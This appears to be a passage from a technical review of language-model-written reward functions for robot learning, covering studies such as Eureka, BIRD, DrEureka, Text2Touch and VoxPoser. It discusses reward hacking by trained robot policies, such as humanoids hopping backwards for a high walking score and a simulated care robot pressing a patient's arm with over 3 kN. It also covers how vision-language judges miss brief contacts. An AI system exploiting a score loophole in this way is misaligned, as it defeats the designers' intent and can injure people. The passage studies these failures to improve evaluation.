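Upgrading the language model can matter more than changing the search. Liu and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, with GPT-4o from 2024 and kept the rest of MLREF unchanged. Average performance on three tasks fell to 41% of its original level. In the bottle-opening task, success fell from 99% to 4%. Removing the component pool, MLREF's central idea, reduced average performance only to 73% of the original level.

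Eureka also improved with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while using far fewer programs. It reached 99% on opening a bottle and 71% on placing an object, two of the tasks where it had fallen far short of the reference reward with GPT-4o-mini. Stacking blocks remained difficult, at 12%. The two studies may have trained their policies for different lengths of time, so the language model may not explain the whole difference.

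Even with a strong model, reward search is not enough for every task. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Robot Creation Through Generation, Verification, and Revision*, used GPT-6 Astra to teach 19 behaviours, including distinctive walks, waving and handstands, to four simulated robots. One of the robots was a small gorilla that Astra had designed. In one condition, Astra revised a reward as Eureka does. In another, it first wrote a reference motion, a planned path for the body and limbs, and RL then trained the robot with a reward for following it. The full system, RoboForge, could revise the motion, the reward or both in response to the robot's attempts.

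Fifty-seven people gave the Eureka-style method an average rating of 2.10, a fixed reference motion 3.60 and RoboForge 3.97. In the handstand task, the gorilla briefly lifted its back legs and then failed with the Eureka-style method. RoboForge changed the planned motion so that the legs folded inward first, and the gorilla completed the handstand.

These tasks suit reference motions. It is easy to calculate whether a robot has walked forward, but a high-stepping walk is easier to demonstrate than to describe as a sum of reward terms. The result is therefore weak evidence about tasks such as opening a drawer, where success is simple to define and the exact movement hardly matters. Li and colleagues also built the Eureka-style baseline themselves.

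In another test, Li and colleagues gave Astra only the tasks and the training tools, without telling it to use reference motions. Astra still created them in 16 of the 19 tasks and revised them in seven, and its policies averaged 3.61. Because it usually chose to combine RL with a planned motion, the reward no longer had to describe the whole behaviour.

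## Can a robot score well and still behave wrongly?

Some generated rewards fail to raise the task score. The agent that walked in circles in MiniGrid finished its task in about 5% of episodes, so the problem was visible from its low score. A fault is harder to notice when the task score rises but the robot behaves in a way nobody wanted. A search like Eureka's can't correct such a fault by itself, because it keeps whichever reward program leads to the highest score.

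In Lee and colleagues' task of pushing a package with both hands, Eureka's reward produced a policy that threw the package to its target, which still counted as a success.

### Two researchers rate the robots

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes a small study of how well scores match behaviour. Two of its authors watched 257 clips of trained policies on tasks from all four BIRD suites. Every policy came from one of the automated reward-search methods, and the clips covered a range of scores on each task.

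The raters used five-point scales to score completion (whether the robot had achieved the task) and naturalness (whether it had done so in the way the rater expected). They rated the MuJoCo clips only for completion. They saw the clips in random order and did not know which method had produced each one, but they knew the study's purpose.

The two raters agreed more about completion than about naturalness. On clips both rated, their scores correlated at 0.83 for completion (24 clips) and 0.54 for naturalness (17 clips). When a clip came up again without warning, raters repeated their completion score 84% of the time and their naturalness score 62% of the time.

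Of the 75 clips with high completion ratings, 11 (15%) had low naturalness ratings. The researchers chose the clips to cover a range of scores, so 15% is not an estimate of how often this happens in practice.

### Hopping backwards to a high score

The clearest failures were on HumanoidBench's walking and crawling tasks. Nine of the 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but the raters gave all nine a naturalness score of 2 or less. In the published examples, the humanoid flails its limbs as it moves.

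A robot can score well and still behave wrongly partly because the task definition leaves out some of the desired behavior. *HumanoidBench* (2024) defines walking as moving at close to 1 m/s in a fixed direction without falling over. The definition doesn't specify which way the robot should face or how it should move its legs.

RL often finds strange solutions, so BIRD tested whether the training method caused the bad behavior. It used two simple handwritten policies, one that hops along facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both earned about as much reference reward as the high-scoring learned policies, so the loophole is in the reward itself.

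It is less obvious why rocking in place scores well. The reward function may add points for each forward movement and subtract few for the backward movement that follows, as in the back-and-forth loops in MiniGrid.

The BIRD researchers instead scored humanoids by average forward speed when they compared search methods. A robot that rocks back and forth should score close to zero on this measure, because its movements cancel out. But a robot that hops backwards at 1 m/s would still get the full score for walking.

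### Three kilonewtons on a patient's arm

A robot can also score well while doing something dangerous. In one Assistax task, a simulated robot scratches an itch on a patient's arm. One learned policy earned at least 75% of the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3 kN of force, roughly the weight of 300 kg. The BIRD paper cites a safety standard for robots that work near people and concludes that this would cause severe pain.

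This is a single example, and the exact force may be unrealistic because brief force peaks in a simulator depend on how it models contact. But the policy was clearly unsafe to use on a person.

The reference reward for this suite includes terms for contact force, but they may have little effect because the reward is summed over an episode of 1,000 steps. If the robot loses all the reward for one step after a violent push, and nothing more, its total falls by only 0.1%, so a policy that scratches well for the other 999 steps would still get an excellent score.

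Assistax also has a separate preference reward, which measures whether the robot treats the person as they would like. The scratching policy scored poorly on it, which could have served as a warning, but the search ranked policies by the reference reward.

### Why do people and scores disagree?

The table compares the raters' completion scores with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A correlation of 1 would mean that both sets of scores put the clips in the same order.

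| Suite | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) |

Agreement is highest on Meta-World, where success is usually a visible event such as a drawer opening. MuJoCo scores depend on quantities such as distance and speed, which are harder to judge by eye.

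Human ratings correlate weakly with benchmark scores on both Assistax and HumanoidBench, but for nearly opposite reasons. On Assistax, the human ratings were higher than the benchmark scores. A step counts towards the score only if the tool is at its target and the contact force meets a set condition. The raters saw an arm reach the patient and hold a plausible pose, but often could not tell from the camera's distance whether the tool was touching the right spot, so the benchmark score is probably more reliable here.

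On HumanoidBench, people rated the robots lower than the benchmark's reference reward did. That reward gives credit for staying upright and moving forward, but the raters did not regard much of the movement as walking or crawling. The human ratings are probably the better guide here, so HumanoidBench needs a better score. On Assistax, by contrast, a closer camera or a force reading might improve the human ratings.

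The difference between 0.36 and 0.26 means little because the intervals overlap almost entirely. The HumanoidBench figure may also be low partly because the ratings barely vary, which tends to weaken correlations. Of the 73 naturalness ratings on that suite, 70 were the lowest possible, and the raters were highly confident in all 73.

### Is the language model to blame?

People wrote the reference rewards that the humanoids exploited, and the language model never saw their code. The reference rewards would have this flaw no matter who wrote the candidate rewards, as the two hand-written policies show.

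The study also can't show that generated rewards lead to stranger behaviour than human-written ones, because every clip came from an automated search and none showed a policy trained directly on the reference reward. Lee and colleagues did train policies on human-written rewards for their four humanoid tasks. Those policies followed the instructions less closely than Eureka's, with a rating of 0.25 against 0.47, but they also succeeded only 8% of the time, which may partly explain the low rating.

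However, searching through many rewards can make a flawed score more harmful. Suppose one reward program in 20 leads to a policy that exploits a loophole and outscores every policy that does the task as intended. Someone who writes and trains with a single program has a 5% chance of getting such a policy. A search that trains a policy with each of 40 programs and keeps the highest-scoring one has an 87% chance (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). This can happen even if the language model never looks for the loophole, because the search selects policies by score.

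The BIRD researchers predict that the gap between score and naturalness will widen as search methods improve, unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. They did not test whether stronger methods produce less natural behaviour.

Their own data give some evidence against this prediction. Across the 214 clips rated for naturalness, higher scores correlated with more natural behaviour (0.47), and the correlation was stronger on Meta-World (0.71). A robot that fails at its task usually looks unnatural too, so a better search may at first improve both the score and naturalness. The prediction is more plausible for high-scoring policies, which already complete the task and may find it easiest to gain more points by exploiting the score.

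### Correcting the robot in words

One remedy is to let a person guide the search. Ma and colleagues tried this with a humanoid learning to run, using one reward program per round instead of 16.

The first reward function rewarded forward speed and penalised falling and energy use. The humanoid moved in squat jumps, so the person asked for something more like running. GPT-4 added rewards for alternating the legs and keeping the torso upright, and a penalty for having both feet off the ground. The humanoid then waddled like a duck with its torso very low. After a second comment, GPT-4 added a penalty for a low torso, and the humanoid hopped on one foot.

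GPT-4 responded to the hopping by penalising uneven use of the legs, but it also dropped the penalty for a low torso. The person noticed and asked GPT-4 to restore that penalty, which it did in the fifth and final version.

Some of the new terms described running poorly. Runners regularly have both feet off the ground, so a working penalty for this would discourage the running the person had asked for. The term for alternating legs rewarded the difference between two joint positions at each moment, so a robot could earn the reward by holding a single pose. The comments still worked because the person was reacting to the robot's behaviour and did not have to find these errors in the code.

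Ma and colleagues then showed 20 students two videos in random order, one of the humanoid trained with human comments and one of the best humanoid from the ordinary Eureka search, which selects for speed. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with comments, although it ran a little more slowly. Ma and colleagues describe its gait as safer and more stable.

The preferred humanoid would have lost on the task score, so this is a good example of a score missing something people care about. The result is weak evidence for the method in general, because all 20 students judged the same pair of policies on one task. The feedback also required some expertise. Ma and colleagues kept the comments colloquial, but the last one depended on someone noticing that a term had disappeared from the code.

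The process takes little computing because it uses five reward programs instead of up to 400, but a person has to watch a video of the robot after every round. That person can correct only what the video shows, and a robot that presses too hard on a patient's arm may look gentle on video.

### Can a vision-language model judge behaviour?

A vision-language model could watch the videos instead, as in Lee and colleagues' RDA. On the package task, RDA's policy reached a 100% success rate early in the search, when its rating for following the instruction was 0.30. Later revisions raised that rating to 0.68, while Eureka's policy was rated 0.28.

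Lee and colleagues also tested the visual feedback separately, on the package task and a task in which a robot arm plugs in a charger. Adding a VLM's analysis of the videos to a version of Eureka raised the average rating, again given by another VLM, from 0.35 to 0.82.

BIRD compared a VLM, Claude Opus 5, with its human raters by measuring how far their ratings of completion were from the benchmark score. People were off by about 0.23 on average, whether the policy was poor, middling or good. Opus 5 was about as close as people on poor policies and slightly closer on middling ones, but it was off by about 0.42 on good ones.

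Some of that error could reflect correct judgments by the model. If a robot gets a high benchmark score for walking by hopping backwards, the model is right to rate it lower. But the human raters had the same reason to disagree with the benchmark, and their error did not increase on good policies. If the weakness is real, it matters most late in a search, when the model has to distinguish a good policy from a very good one.

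A judge also receives only a few frames from each attempt. In BIRD, the VLM received 20 evenly spaced frames from a 1,000-step episode, or one every 50 steps, so a dangerous push that lasts a single step has a 2% chance of appearing in one of them. *RoboJev* (2026), which presents an open VLM judge for robot tasks, also lists as a limitation that a judge can miss a brief contact, a spill or a recovery when the frames are widely spaced.

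The camera angle can hide the outcome. In BIRD, the VLM scored clips in which the part that mattered was hidden from view. The researchers discovered this only when people inspected the clips, and then re-rendered the videos.

Even a good camera view may not show contact. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) tested whether VLMs can recognise collisions and warn of them in advance. A human expert did better than every model. With all camera views available, the expert raised a false alarm on 22.2% of near misses, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so more than three times as often. When the only cameras were on the robot, the expert also struggled with the type of collision that the models found hardest. No camera covered the robot's whole body, and light contact left no visible trace.

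Force is even harder to estimate from images. *Can Visual World Models See Force?* (2026) tested vision models, including video models and models built to control robots. Most of the models that focused on the gripper still predicted only a fraction of the peak force. For a contact that peaked at 20.9 N, the video model V-JEPA estimated 18.2 N from the person's viewpoint and 6.4 N from the gripper's camera. In another contact, the gripper's camera gave the higher estimate, so choosing one view wouldn't solve the problem. The paper didn't test the VLM judges used in reward design, but those judges work from the same sort of images.

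A simulator can supply some of the missing information. BIRD recommends giving a VLM judge the measurements that a task depends on, such as velocity when the goal is a certain speed. The paper's own method, ERA-U, already gives its judge data on the robot's state. However, none of the methods tested, including ERA-U, achieved both consistent success and natural behaviour on Assistax or HumanoidBench. This result does not fully test the recommendation, because ERA-U's judge was asked to rate completion, not naturalness.

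Having people review only the doubtful cases would save effort, but raters may not know which of their ratings are doubtful. In BIRD, people's low-confidence ratings were off by 0.27 on average, their medium-confidence ratings by 0.32, and their high-confidence ratings by 0.19. These figures are very uncertain, but they give no reason to check only the low-confidence ratings.

### Putting limits into the score

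The most direct remedy is to include the missing requirement in the task score. This idea predates rewards written by language models. *Assistive Gym* (2019), a simulator for robots that help people with everyday tasks, adds a human preference reward to the reward for completing the task. For example, a robot helping someone drink loses reward for applying force anywhere but the mouth. Each preference has its own weight, and the designer can switch it on or off for each task.

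*Assistax* (2025) uses three preferences: a range for contact force, a range for the speed of the robot's hand or tool, and a penalty for each new contact after the first, to discourage poking. Together they account for 40% to 50% of the maximum reward per step. The preferences are also part of the robot's input, so a single policy could learn to treat different people differently.

Adding these terms to the score would help a search reject policies that are rough throughout an episode, but it might not prevent one dangerous push. If the penalty can't exceed the preferences' share of a single step's reward, a 3 kN push lowers the score by at most half a step's reward, or about 0.05% of the total in a 1,000-step episode. A firm limit would work better against such pushes. For example, the score could count an episode as a failure if the force ever exceeds a safe maximum.

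A force limit in the task score lets the search reject policies that exceed it, but the policy learns only from the generated reward. The language model therefore needs the limit in its prompt too, so that it can include a force penalty in the reward. If the penalty is too large, the robot may learn to avoid touching the patient at all, which is safe but prevents it from scratching an itch.

Force limits are fairly easy to add in a simulator, which already calculates contact forces. Naturalness has no such measurement, and even the two BIRD raters often disagreed about it on robot-arm tasks. They almost always agreed about the humanoids, and there a few simple checks could remove the worst behaviour. A walking score could require the robot to face the way it is going and to put one foot in front of the other. Each check closes a loophole that somebody has already seen, so a wider search may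 still find another.

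## Do generated rewards work on physical robots?

A simulated robot can run its motors at full power without overheating, and falls don't damage it. If pushing harder makes the robot faster, its task score rises, so a search like Eureka's tends to favour reward programs without penalties for torque or jerky movement. On a real robot, a policy trained with such a reward can burn out the motors or trip their safety cut-off. The policy may also rely on details that the simulator gets slightly wrong, such as how well the feet grip the floor.

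Yu and colleagues ran into this problem with their real arm and wrote an extra reward term by hand to steady it. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) gave this work to GPT-4 as well. GPT-4 first writes a reward from a prompt that includes safety instructions. A test in simulation then measures how far the physics can change before the resulting policy fails, and GPT-4 uses those limits to decide how much to vary the physics in a last round of training. This variation, known as domain randomization, trains the policy on many values of friction and mass, so it is more likely to cope with the real ones, which nobody knows exactly.

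### Asking for safe movement

Penalties added to a finished reward can make the robot overly cautious if they are too large. Ma and colleagues instead asked for safety in the prompt, so that GPT-4 could balance the penalties against the rest of the reward.

The main task was to make a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, run forward at 2 m/s. The safety instruction specified that the policy would run on a real robot and should be steady, with a level torso about 0.34 m above the ground, smooth leg movements and joints within their limits. An engineer would have to know most of this already, so a human still did some of the reward design, in words.

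GPT-4's final reward multiplies five terms:

reward = speed × height × orientation × joint limits × smoothness

The speed term is e^(−|v − 2|), where v is the forward speed in m/s, and the height term is e^(−5|h − 0.34|), where h is the torso height in metres. The joint-limit term is 0 if any joint is past its limit and 1 otherwise.

Because the terms are multiplied, poor posture lowers the reward even at the target speed. Suppose robot A runs at exactly 2 m/s with its torso 10 cm too low, and robot B runs at 1.7 m/s with the correct posture. If the other terms are all 1, A's reward is 0.61 and B's is 0.74. The reward that Eureka produced without the safety instruction has no height term. Its speed term is 1 for A and 0.96 for B, so it slightly favours the robot with the bad posture.

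The safety instruction changes which programs GPT-4 proposes, but the task score used to pick the winner still measured only speed, so the search can still choose the least protective program. The generated reward also omits standard safeguards that the human-written reward for this robot includes, namely penalties on motor torque and joint acceleration.

### How far can the physics change?

The next stage tests the policy trained with the new reward. A script varies one physics parameter at a time, keeping the others at their defaults, and checks whether the policy still succeeds. The lowest and highest values at which it succeeds become that parameter's limits. This takes little compute because it requires no further training.

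GPT-4 then receives the limits, along with a warning that too much variation makes the task harder to learn. It chooses which parameters to vary and a range for each, and explains its choices. In one answer, it kept to the lower half of the allowed range for bounciness because running doesn't involve much bouncing. The table shows some of the ranges from that answer.

| Parameter | Values tested | Limits found | GPT-4's range |
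|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Added mass (kg) | −10 to 10 | −5 to 5 | −2 to 2 |
| Motor strength (1 = normal) | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.75 to 1.75 |
| Sudden push (m/s) | 0 to 10 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Change in gravity (m/s²) | −10 to 10 | −1 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |

A policy may handle weak motors and extra mass separately but fail when both occur together, and the test does not check for this. GPT-4's narrower ranges reduce the risk but do not eliminate it.

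GPT-4 wrote 16 sets of ranges, and Ma and colleagues trained new policies with each set and tested all of them on the robot.

### Results on a real quadruped

The Go1 ran along a 5 m track in the lab. GPT-4 wrote all the generated rewards in the table, and it was given the safety instruction for all but the first.

| Reward | Physics ranges in training | Real speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, no safety instruction (plain Eureka) | None | 0.00 |
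| Generated | None | 1.21 |
| Human-written | Human-chosen | 1.32 |
| Generated | Human-chosen | 1.35 |
| Generated | The full limits | 1.43 |
| Generated | Random ranges within the limits | 0.98 |
| Generated | GPT-4's choice without the limits | 0.09 |
| Generated | GPT-4's choice within the limits, average of 16 | 1.66 |
| Generated | GPT-4's choice within the limits, best of 16 | 1.83 |

The robot trained with plain Eureka fell face-first at the starting line. In simulation it had learned to move on three feet with its hip dragging on the ground, which didn't work on a real floor.

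Plain Eureka also lacked domain randomization, so comparing it with the full method doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. Comparing it with the second row does, because neither policy trained with varied physics. In simulation, the policy trained without the safety instruction was slightly faster, at 1.83 m/s against 1.70 m/s. On the real robot, it fell over and scored 0.0 m/s, while the policy trained with the instruction walked at 1.21 m/s. This compares only two finished rewards, though, and another search without the instruction might have found a less awkward gait. The paper also doesn't test whether plain Eureka's reward would have worked on the robot with domain randomization.

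The generated reward was no better than the human-written one when both used the human-chosen ranges. The difference between 1.35 and 1.32 m/s is far smaller than the variation between runs. Most of DrEureka's advantage over the human design therefore came from the physics ranges.

GPT-4 could choose good ranges only when it knew the limits. Without them, 15 of the 16 policies were jerky and dangerous, and many immediately triggered the robot's motor protection. Ma and colleagues counted these 15 as 0 m/s, so the average of 0.09 m/s implies that the remaining policy ran at about 1.4 m/s. Giving GPT-4 the very wide ranges from the "values tested" column also produced 15 failures out of 16. These failures suggest that GPT-4 wasn't simply recalling the published human-chosen ranges for this robot, since it could have used them without the limits.

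Two older methods that adjust the ranges after each round of tests on the robot reached 1.46 and 1.28 m/s with the same limits and the same number of tests. They took 10 and 20 hours, compared with 3 for DrEureka, because they can't train all their policies at once.

### Is the comparison with the human design fair?

The best speed of 1.83 m/s overstates what a user could expect, because Ma and colleagues found the fastest policy by testing policies from all 16 sets of ranges on the robot. They list as a limitation that they have no way to choose a policy beforehand. The policies' simulated scores aren't directly comparable because each policy trains under different physics. Picking a policy at random would give 1.66 m/s on average, which is still 26% faster than the human design.

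The human design also had to train one policy to run at many speeds, while DrEureka's policies only had to learn the test speed of 2 m/s. DrEureka could vary four joint properties, such as stiffness and damping, that the human design left fixed. However, the human reward relied on a schedule that gradually raised the target speed, and the generated reward needed no schedule. When the researchers removed the schedule and trained for 2 m/s from the start, the policy trained with the human reward made little progress in simulation.

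### Turning a cube by touch alone

The second test used the LEAP hand, a low-cost robot hand with 16 joints. The hand had 20 seconds to turn a cube as far as possible without dropping it. The policy received only the joint angles over time, with no visual input.

DrEureka's best policy turned the cube 9.39 radians, or about one and a half turns, compared with 3.24 radians for the human design. Neither dropped it. The average DrEureka policy turned the cube 4.67 radians but held it for only 16.3 seconds, so some dropped it. A user who couldn't test all 16 policies would be choosing between more rotation on average from DrEureka and a safer grip from the human design.

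Part of the gain may come from differences between the two rewards. The human-written reward stops increasing once the robot turns faster than 0.25 radians per second, or 5 radians in 20 seconds, while the generated reward keeps increasing. This cap can't explain the whole gain, because the robot turned well under 5 radians with the human-written reward. The generated reward also omits the human-written reward's penalties for torque and motor work, although the prompt specified smooth and steady movement.

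### Walking on a yoga ball

The Go1 then had to balance and walk on an inflated yoga ball, a task with no existing human design. The simulator modeled the ball as rigid, so the researchers told GPT-4 that the real one was hollow, soft and bouncy and asked it to allow for this when choosing the physics ranges.

In the lab, the robot stayed on the ball for 15.4 seconds on average, compared with 10.7 seconds in simulation, where training included random pushes and varied physics. A person held a loose tether, level with the robot, to keep it within a small area without lifting it. Outdoors, the policy ran for more than four minutes. The robot crossed grass, pavements and wooden bridges, and kept its balance when someone kicked the ball or let air out of it. The outdoor runs were demonstrations, with no success rate reported.

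People still contributed a good deal. The prompt specified how strongly GPT-4 should scale any torque penalty, and the simulation predicted the motors' responses with a neural network trained on data from the real robot. The result shows that the method can handle a new task when much of the simulation already exists.

### A stronger test of the reward alone

There is still much less evidence from physical robots than from simulation. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of programs that language models write for robots, notes that researchers rarely measure whether success in a simulator carries over to the real world.

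The strongest result since DrEureka is from *Text2Touch* (Field, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which used a four-fingered Allegro hand with touch sensors to rotate household objects around three axes, with the palm facing up or down. The hand had to hold each object off the palm throughout. *Text2Touch* kept an existing human-designed training method and changed only the reward, so it isolates the reward's effect better than DrEureka does.

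A teacher policy first learned in simulation with full information, such as the object's exact position. A student policy then learned to copy the teacher using only touch and joint readings, and this student controlled the real hand. The table compares the students' results in simulation, on shapes they had not seen in training, with their results on the real hand. Each attempt lasted up to 30 seconds.

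| Author of the reward | Turns, simulated | Seconds held, simulated | Turns, real | Seconds held, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.44 | 25.1 | 0.99 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | 2.62 | 22.5 | 1.18 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.68 | 21.3 | 1.28 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.47 | 23.4 | 1.37 | 25.1 |

All three generated rewards beat the human-designed one on the real hand, so the result doesn't depend on picking the best policy afterwards. DeepSeek-R1's policy turned objects further than the human design in four of the six combinations of palm direction and axis, but slightly less far in the other two.

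Simulation didn't predict how the policies would rank on the real robot. The policy trained with the human-designed reward held objects longest in simulation but dropped them soonest in reality. Field and colleagues suggest that the faster policies learned to react to small changes in contact. This was a weakness in simulation, where contacts are rigid. The real sensors give smoother signals, which may have let the hand detect a slip early and adjust its grip. They didn't test this explanation.

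With Eureka's original prompt, none of the five language models tested produced a reward that solved the task. The researchers had to list all of the more than 70 available variables with their types, and let the model scale the bonus for success and the penalty for dropping the object. Even then, the solve rate ranged from 10% with Llama 3.1 to 84% with GPT-4o. The best generated rewards were simpler than the human-written one, with 5 to 12 variables instead of 66.

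### Shoes, books and a steadier trot

Patel, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-to-Sim-to-Real Approach to Robotic Manipulation*, tested a robot arm that placed shoes on a rack and pushed shoes and books into position. They scanned the real objects into a simulator and marked numbered points on them. A VLM wrote code that set a target position for each point. People had already written the reward terms for reaching those targets. This reward design is closer to Language to Rewards than to Eureka.

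Across four tasks with ten real attempts each, the arm succeeded 26 times out of 40 with the VLM's targets and 31 times with targets set by a person. Average success fell by about 11 percentage points from simulation to reality in both cases, so the VLM's targets transferred as well as the human ones, though they were already somewhat worse in simulation. Many of the real failures happened because the grasps differed from those in simulation or because the VLM chose the wrong points.

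Patel and colleagues also measured the effect of domain randomization, using the human-set targets. For pushing a shoe, it lowered the success rate in simulation from 92% to 87% but raised real-world successes from two to seven out of ten attempts. Without it, the arm often crushed the shoe or knocked it out of line. A search that picked the policy with the highest score in a simulator without randomization would have chosen the one that did worse on the real robot.

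Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues reported in *ROOT* (October 2026) that a real Unitree Go2 quadruped trotted with a generated reward. During the search, a video model described how each simulated policy moved, and the system used those descriptions to choose a policy before any test on the robot. DrEureka had to test every candidate on hardware, which this method avoids.

Over seven or eight trials per controller, the generated policy stepped more regularly than both Unitree's MPC controller and an RL controller trained with a human-written reward. It also kept its diagonal pairs of legs in a more consistent rhythm, although the MPC controller was closer to the ideal timing, in which both legs of a pair land together. The hardware test covers one gait and measures how smoothly and regularly the robot moves, so it gives little evidence about speed or how often the robot falls.

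### Checking a reward without running it on the robot

*AURA* (2025) used language models to write training schedules, including rewards, for a 0.6 m humanoid, but its tests on the real robot were only qualitative.

*Causal Reward World Models* (2026) avoided the risk to hardware by checking generated rewards on recorded movements. People steered a real robot through tasks such as picking up a cube, with some successes and some failures, and the researchers calculated how much reward each recording would have earned. As in CARD's check on stored attempts, a good reward should rank the successful recording of a pair above the failed one. Rewards written with the paper's method did so about 96.5% of the time, compared with 53.9% for rewards a language model wrote without it and 50% expected by chance.

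This is an easy way to reject a bad reward before training, but it can't replace a test of the trained policy, because the recordings contain only movements that a person chose to make. Plain Eureka's reward might well have ranked a walking Go1 above a fallen one, but the policy trained with it still earned that reward by dragging the robot's hip along the ground.

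## How does VoxPoser turn an instruction into a cost map?

VoxPoser avoids many of the problems that generated rewards have on physical robots, because it plans on a map built from camera images of the real scene. It does not need a policy trained in a simulator, which might not transfer to the real robot.

Shortly before VoxPoser, Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues trained a neural network to turn a sentence into a cost map (*Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback*, 2022).

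### Learning cost maps from examples

The planner that Sharma and colleagues worked with used a form of model predictive control to reduce the robot's straight-line distance to a goal, looking 30 steps ahead. It got stuck in 6.4% of cases, when getting past an object would have meant moving away from the goal for a while. To help it, a person could type a correction such as "go to the left of the bleach", and a neural network turned the sentence into extra costs for the planner to add to its own.

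The network receives an overhead image, the robot's position and the instruction. It combines CLIP, a pretrained model that relates images to text, with a U-Net, a type of network that outputs an image. It produces two 2D costmaps, one for position and one for speed, and a mask that marks where the costs apply. For a goal such as "left of the bottle", the mask is a path to that spot. For a constraint such as "go slower", the mask covers the whole map.

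Constraints apply for the rest of the task. If a correction names an intermediate stop, that stop replaces the original goal until the robot reaches it. The planner then returns to the original goal.

The training data came from 100 simulated scenes, each with two of four objects: a cracker box, a bleach bottle, a can of Spam and a bottle of mustard. Each successful path to a goal became an example. Cells on the path got a cost that fell steadily towards the goal, and the mask marked the path. For "stay away" instructions, the researchers calculated the map directly from the distance to the object.

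One correction fixed 81% of the planner's failures, and a second raised this to 93%. Overall success rose from 94% to 98% with one correction and 99% with two.

The network did less well when the sentence was the only information about the goal. On scenes that the planner could normally solve, it succeeded 69% of the time. "Stay away" instructions worked in 95% of cases, but "left of" worked in 45% and "behind" in 20%. Success also depended heavily on distance, falling for "left of" from 82% on short paths to 12% on long ones.

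On a real arm with its gripper kept at a fixed height near the table, the network handled 17 of 20 new phrasings but only 4 of 10 new objects. It could guide the arm to a plate or a fork, but not to a banana or a book. When the scene contained two objects of the same kind, it drew a path to each.

### From one instruction to several programs

VoxPoser requires no new training to recognise a banana, because its map-building code calls pretrained vision models. Huang and colleagues give GPT-4 several prompts with different jobs, and the code written under one prompt can call the next. For "open the top drawer and watch out for the vase", the work proceeds roughly like this:

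1. One prompt splits the instruction into sub-tasks.
2. A second prompt takes a single sub-task, chooses which maps it needs and describes each map in words.
3. Further prompts turn each description into code that fills the map.
4. Another prompt handles requests for objects and parts, such as "top drawer handle".

GPT-4 also has to decide what the map should guide, which is the gripper for grasping the handle and the handle itself for pulling the drawer open. In the second case, the planner works out what the robot must do to move the handle.

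In simplified form, the code for reaching the handle might look like this:

```python
gripper = detect("gripper")[0]
handle  = detect("top drawer handle")[0]
vase    = detect("vase")[0]

attract = get_empty_affordance_map()        # all zeros
set_voxel_by_radius(attract, handle.position, radius_cm=1, value=1)

avoid = get_empty_avoidance_map()           # all zeros
set_voxel_by_radius(avoid, vase.position, radius_cm=15, value=1)

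execute(gripper, attract, avoid)
```

Huang and colleagues wrote the functions, and GPT-4 chooses the objects, distances and values. It can also use ordinary array operations to fill any other shape, such as everything on the left side of the table.

The call to `detect` runs three vision models. OWL-ViT, an object detector that accepts free text, draws a box around the handle. Segment Anything then traces the handle's outline within the box, and XMEM tracks that outline across video frames. Two depth cameras at opposite ends of the table measure distances, so the system can place the outline in 3D. `detect` returns the object's centre, the cells it occupies and the average direction its surface faces.

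### Filling in the rest of the grid

Each map is a grid of 100 × 100 × 100 cells, or one million. The code above changes only a few cells in the attraction map and leaves the rest at zero. If the gripper were 40 cm from those few cells, every cell around it would be zero, so the map wouldn't indicate which way to move. RL has the same difficulty with sparse rewards.

VoxPoser therefore smooths both maps. For attraction it uses a distance transform, which sets each cell's value by its distance from the target, so the values rise steadily towards the handle. For avoidance it uses a Gaussian filter, which blurs the edge of the region around the vase so that the penalty fades out over several cells instead of stopping abruptly at 15 cm.

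Three more maps control how the gripper moves. The rotation map starts with the gripper's current orientation in every cell, and GPT-4's code can change the values near the handle so that the gripper faces the drawer. The speed map starts at 1, the normal speed, and a value of 0.5 means half speed. The gripper map holds 1 for closed and 0 for open. These maps do not add to the cost. The planner finds a path using the attraction and avoidance maps, then looks up the orientation, speed and gripper setting for each point along it.

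### Scoring and finding a path

For each sub-task, Huang and colleagues define the best movement as the one that minimises

F_task + F_control, with F_task = − Σⱼ V(pⱼ)

F_task is the path cost from the earlier grid example, where pⱼ is the cell the gripper or object occupies at step j. F_control adds a cost for factors such as effort or time, and the movement must stay within the robot's physical limits.

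Taken literally, the sum in F_task has a weakness that resembles reward flooding. If the cells near the handle have positive values, a path that spends 50 steps among them scores better than one that reaches the handle in ten. A penalty for time can offset this.

In practice, VoxPoser mostly avoids the problem because it uses a greedy search instead of comparing the total costs of complete paths. The search looks at the cells around the current position, steps to the one with the lowest cost and repeats. This is fast enough to run many times during a task, but it can get stuck where every neighbouring cell has a higher cost, much as Sharma and colleagues' planner did. Huang and colleagues note the similarity to potential fields, an older approach to path planning in which goals attract the robot and obstacles repel it.

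### Does the robot go round the vase?

The planner combines the two maps with a weight of 2 for attraction and 1 for avoidance. If A is a cell's attraction and O is its nearness to the obstacle, the cost of entering it is

cost = −2A + O

Suppose the gripper has reached a point where it can either pass beside the vase or step aside. The values below are illustrative.

| Next cell | A | O | Cost |
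|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the vase | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.7 |
| Short detour | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| Long detour | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.5 |

If the short detour is available, it has the lowest cost and the robot takes it. If the only detour is the long one, which leads further from the handle, the robot passes beside the vase. The robot switches to the path beside the vase when the detour's attraction falls below 0.4.

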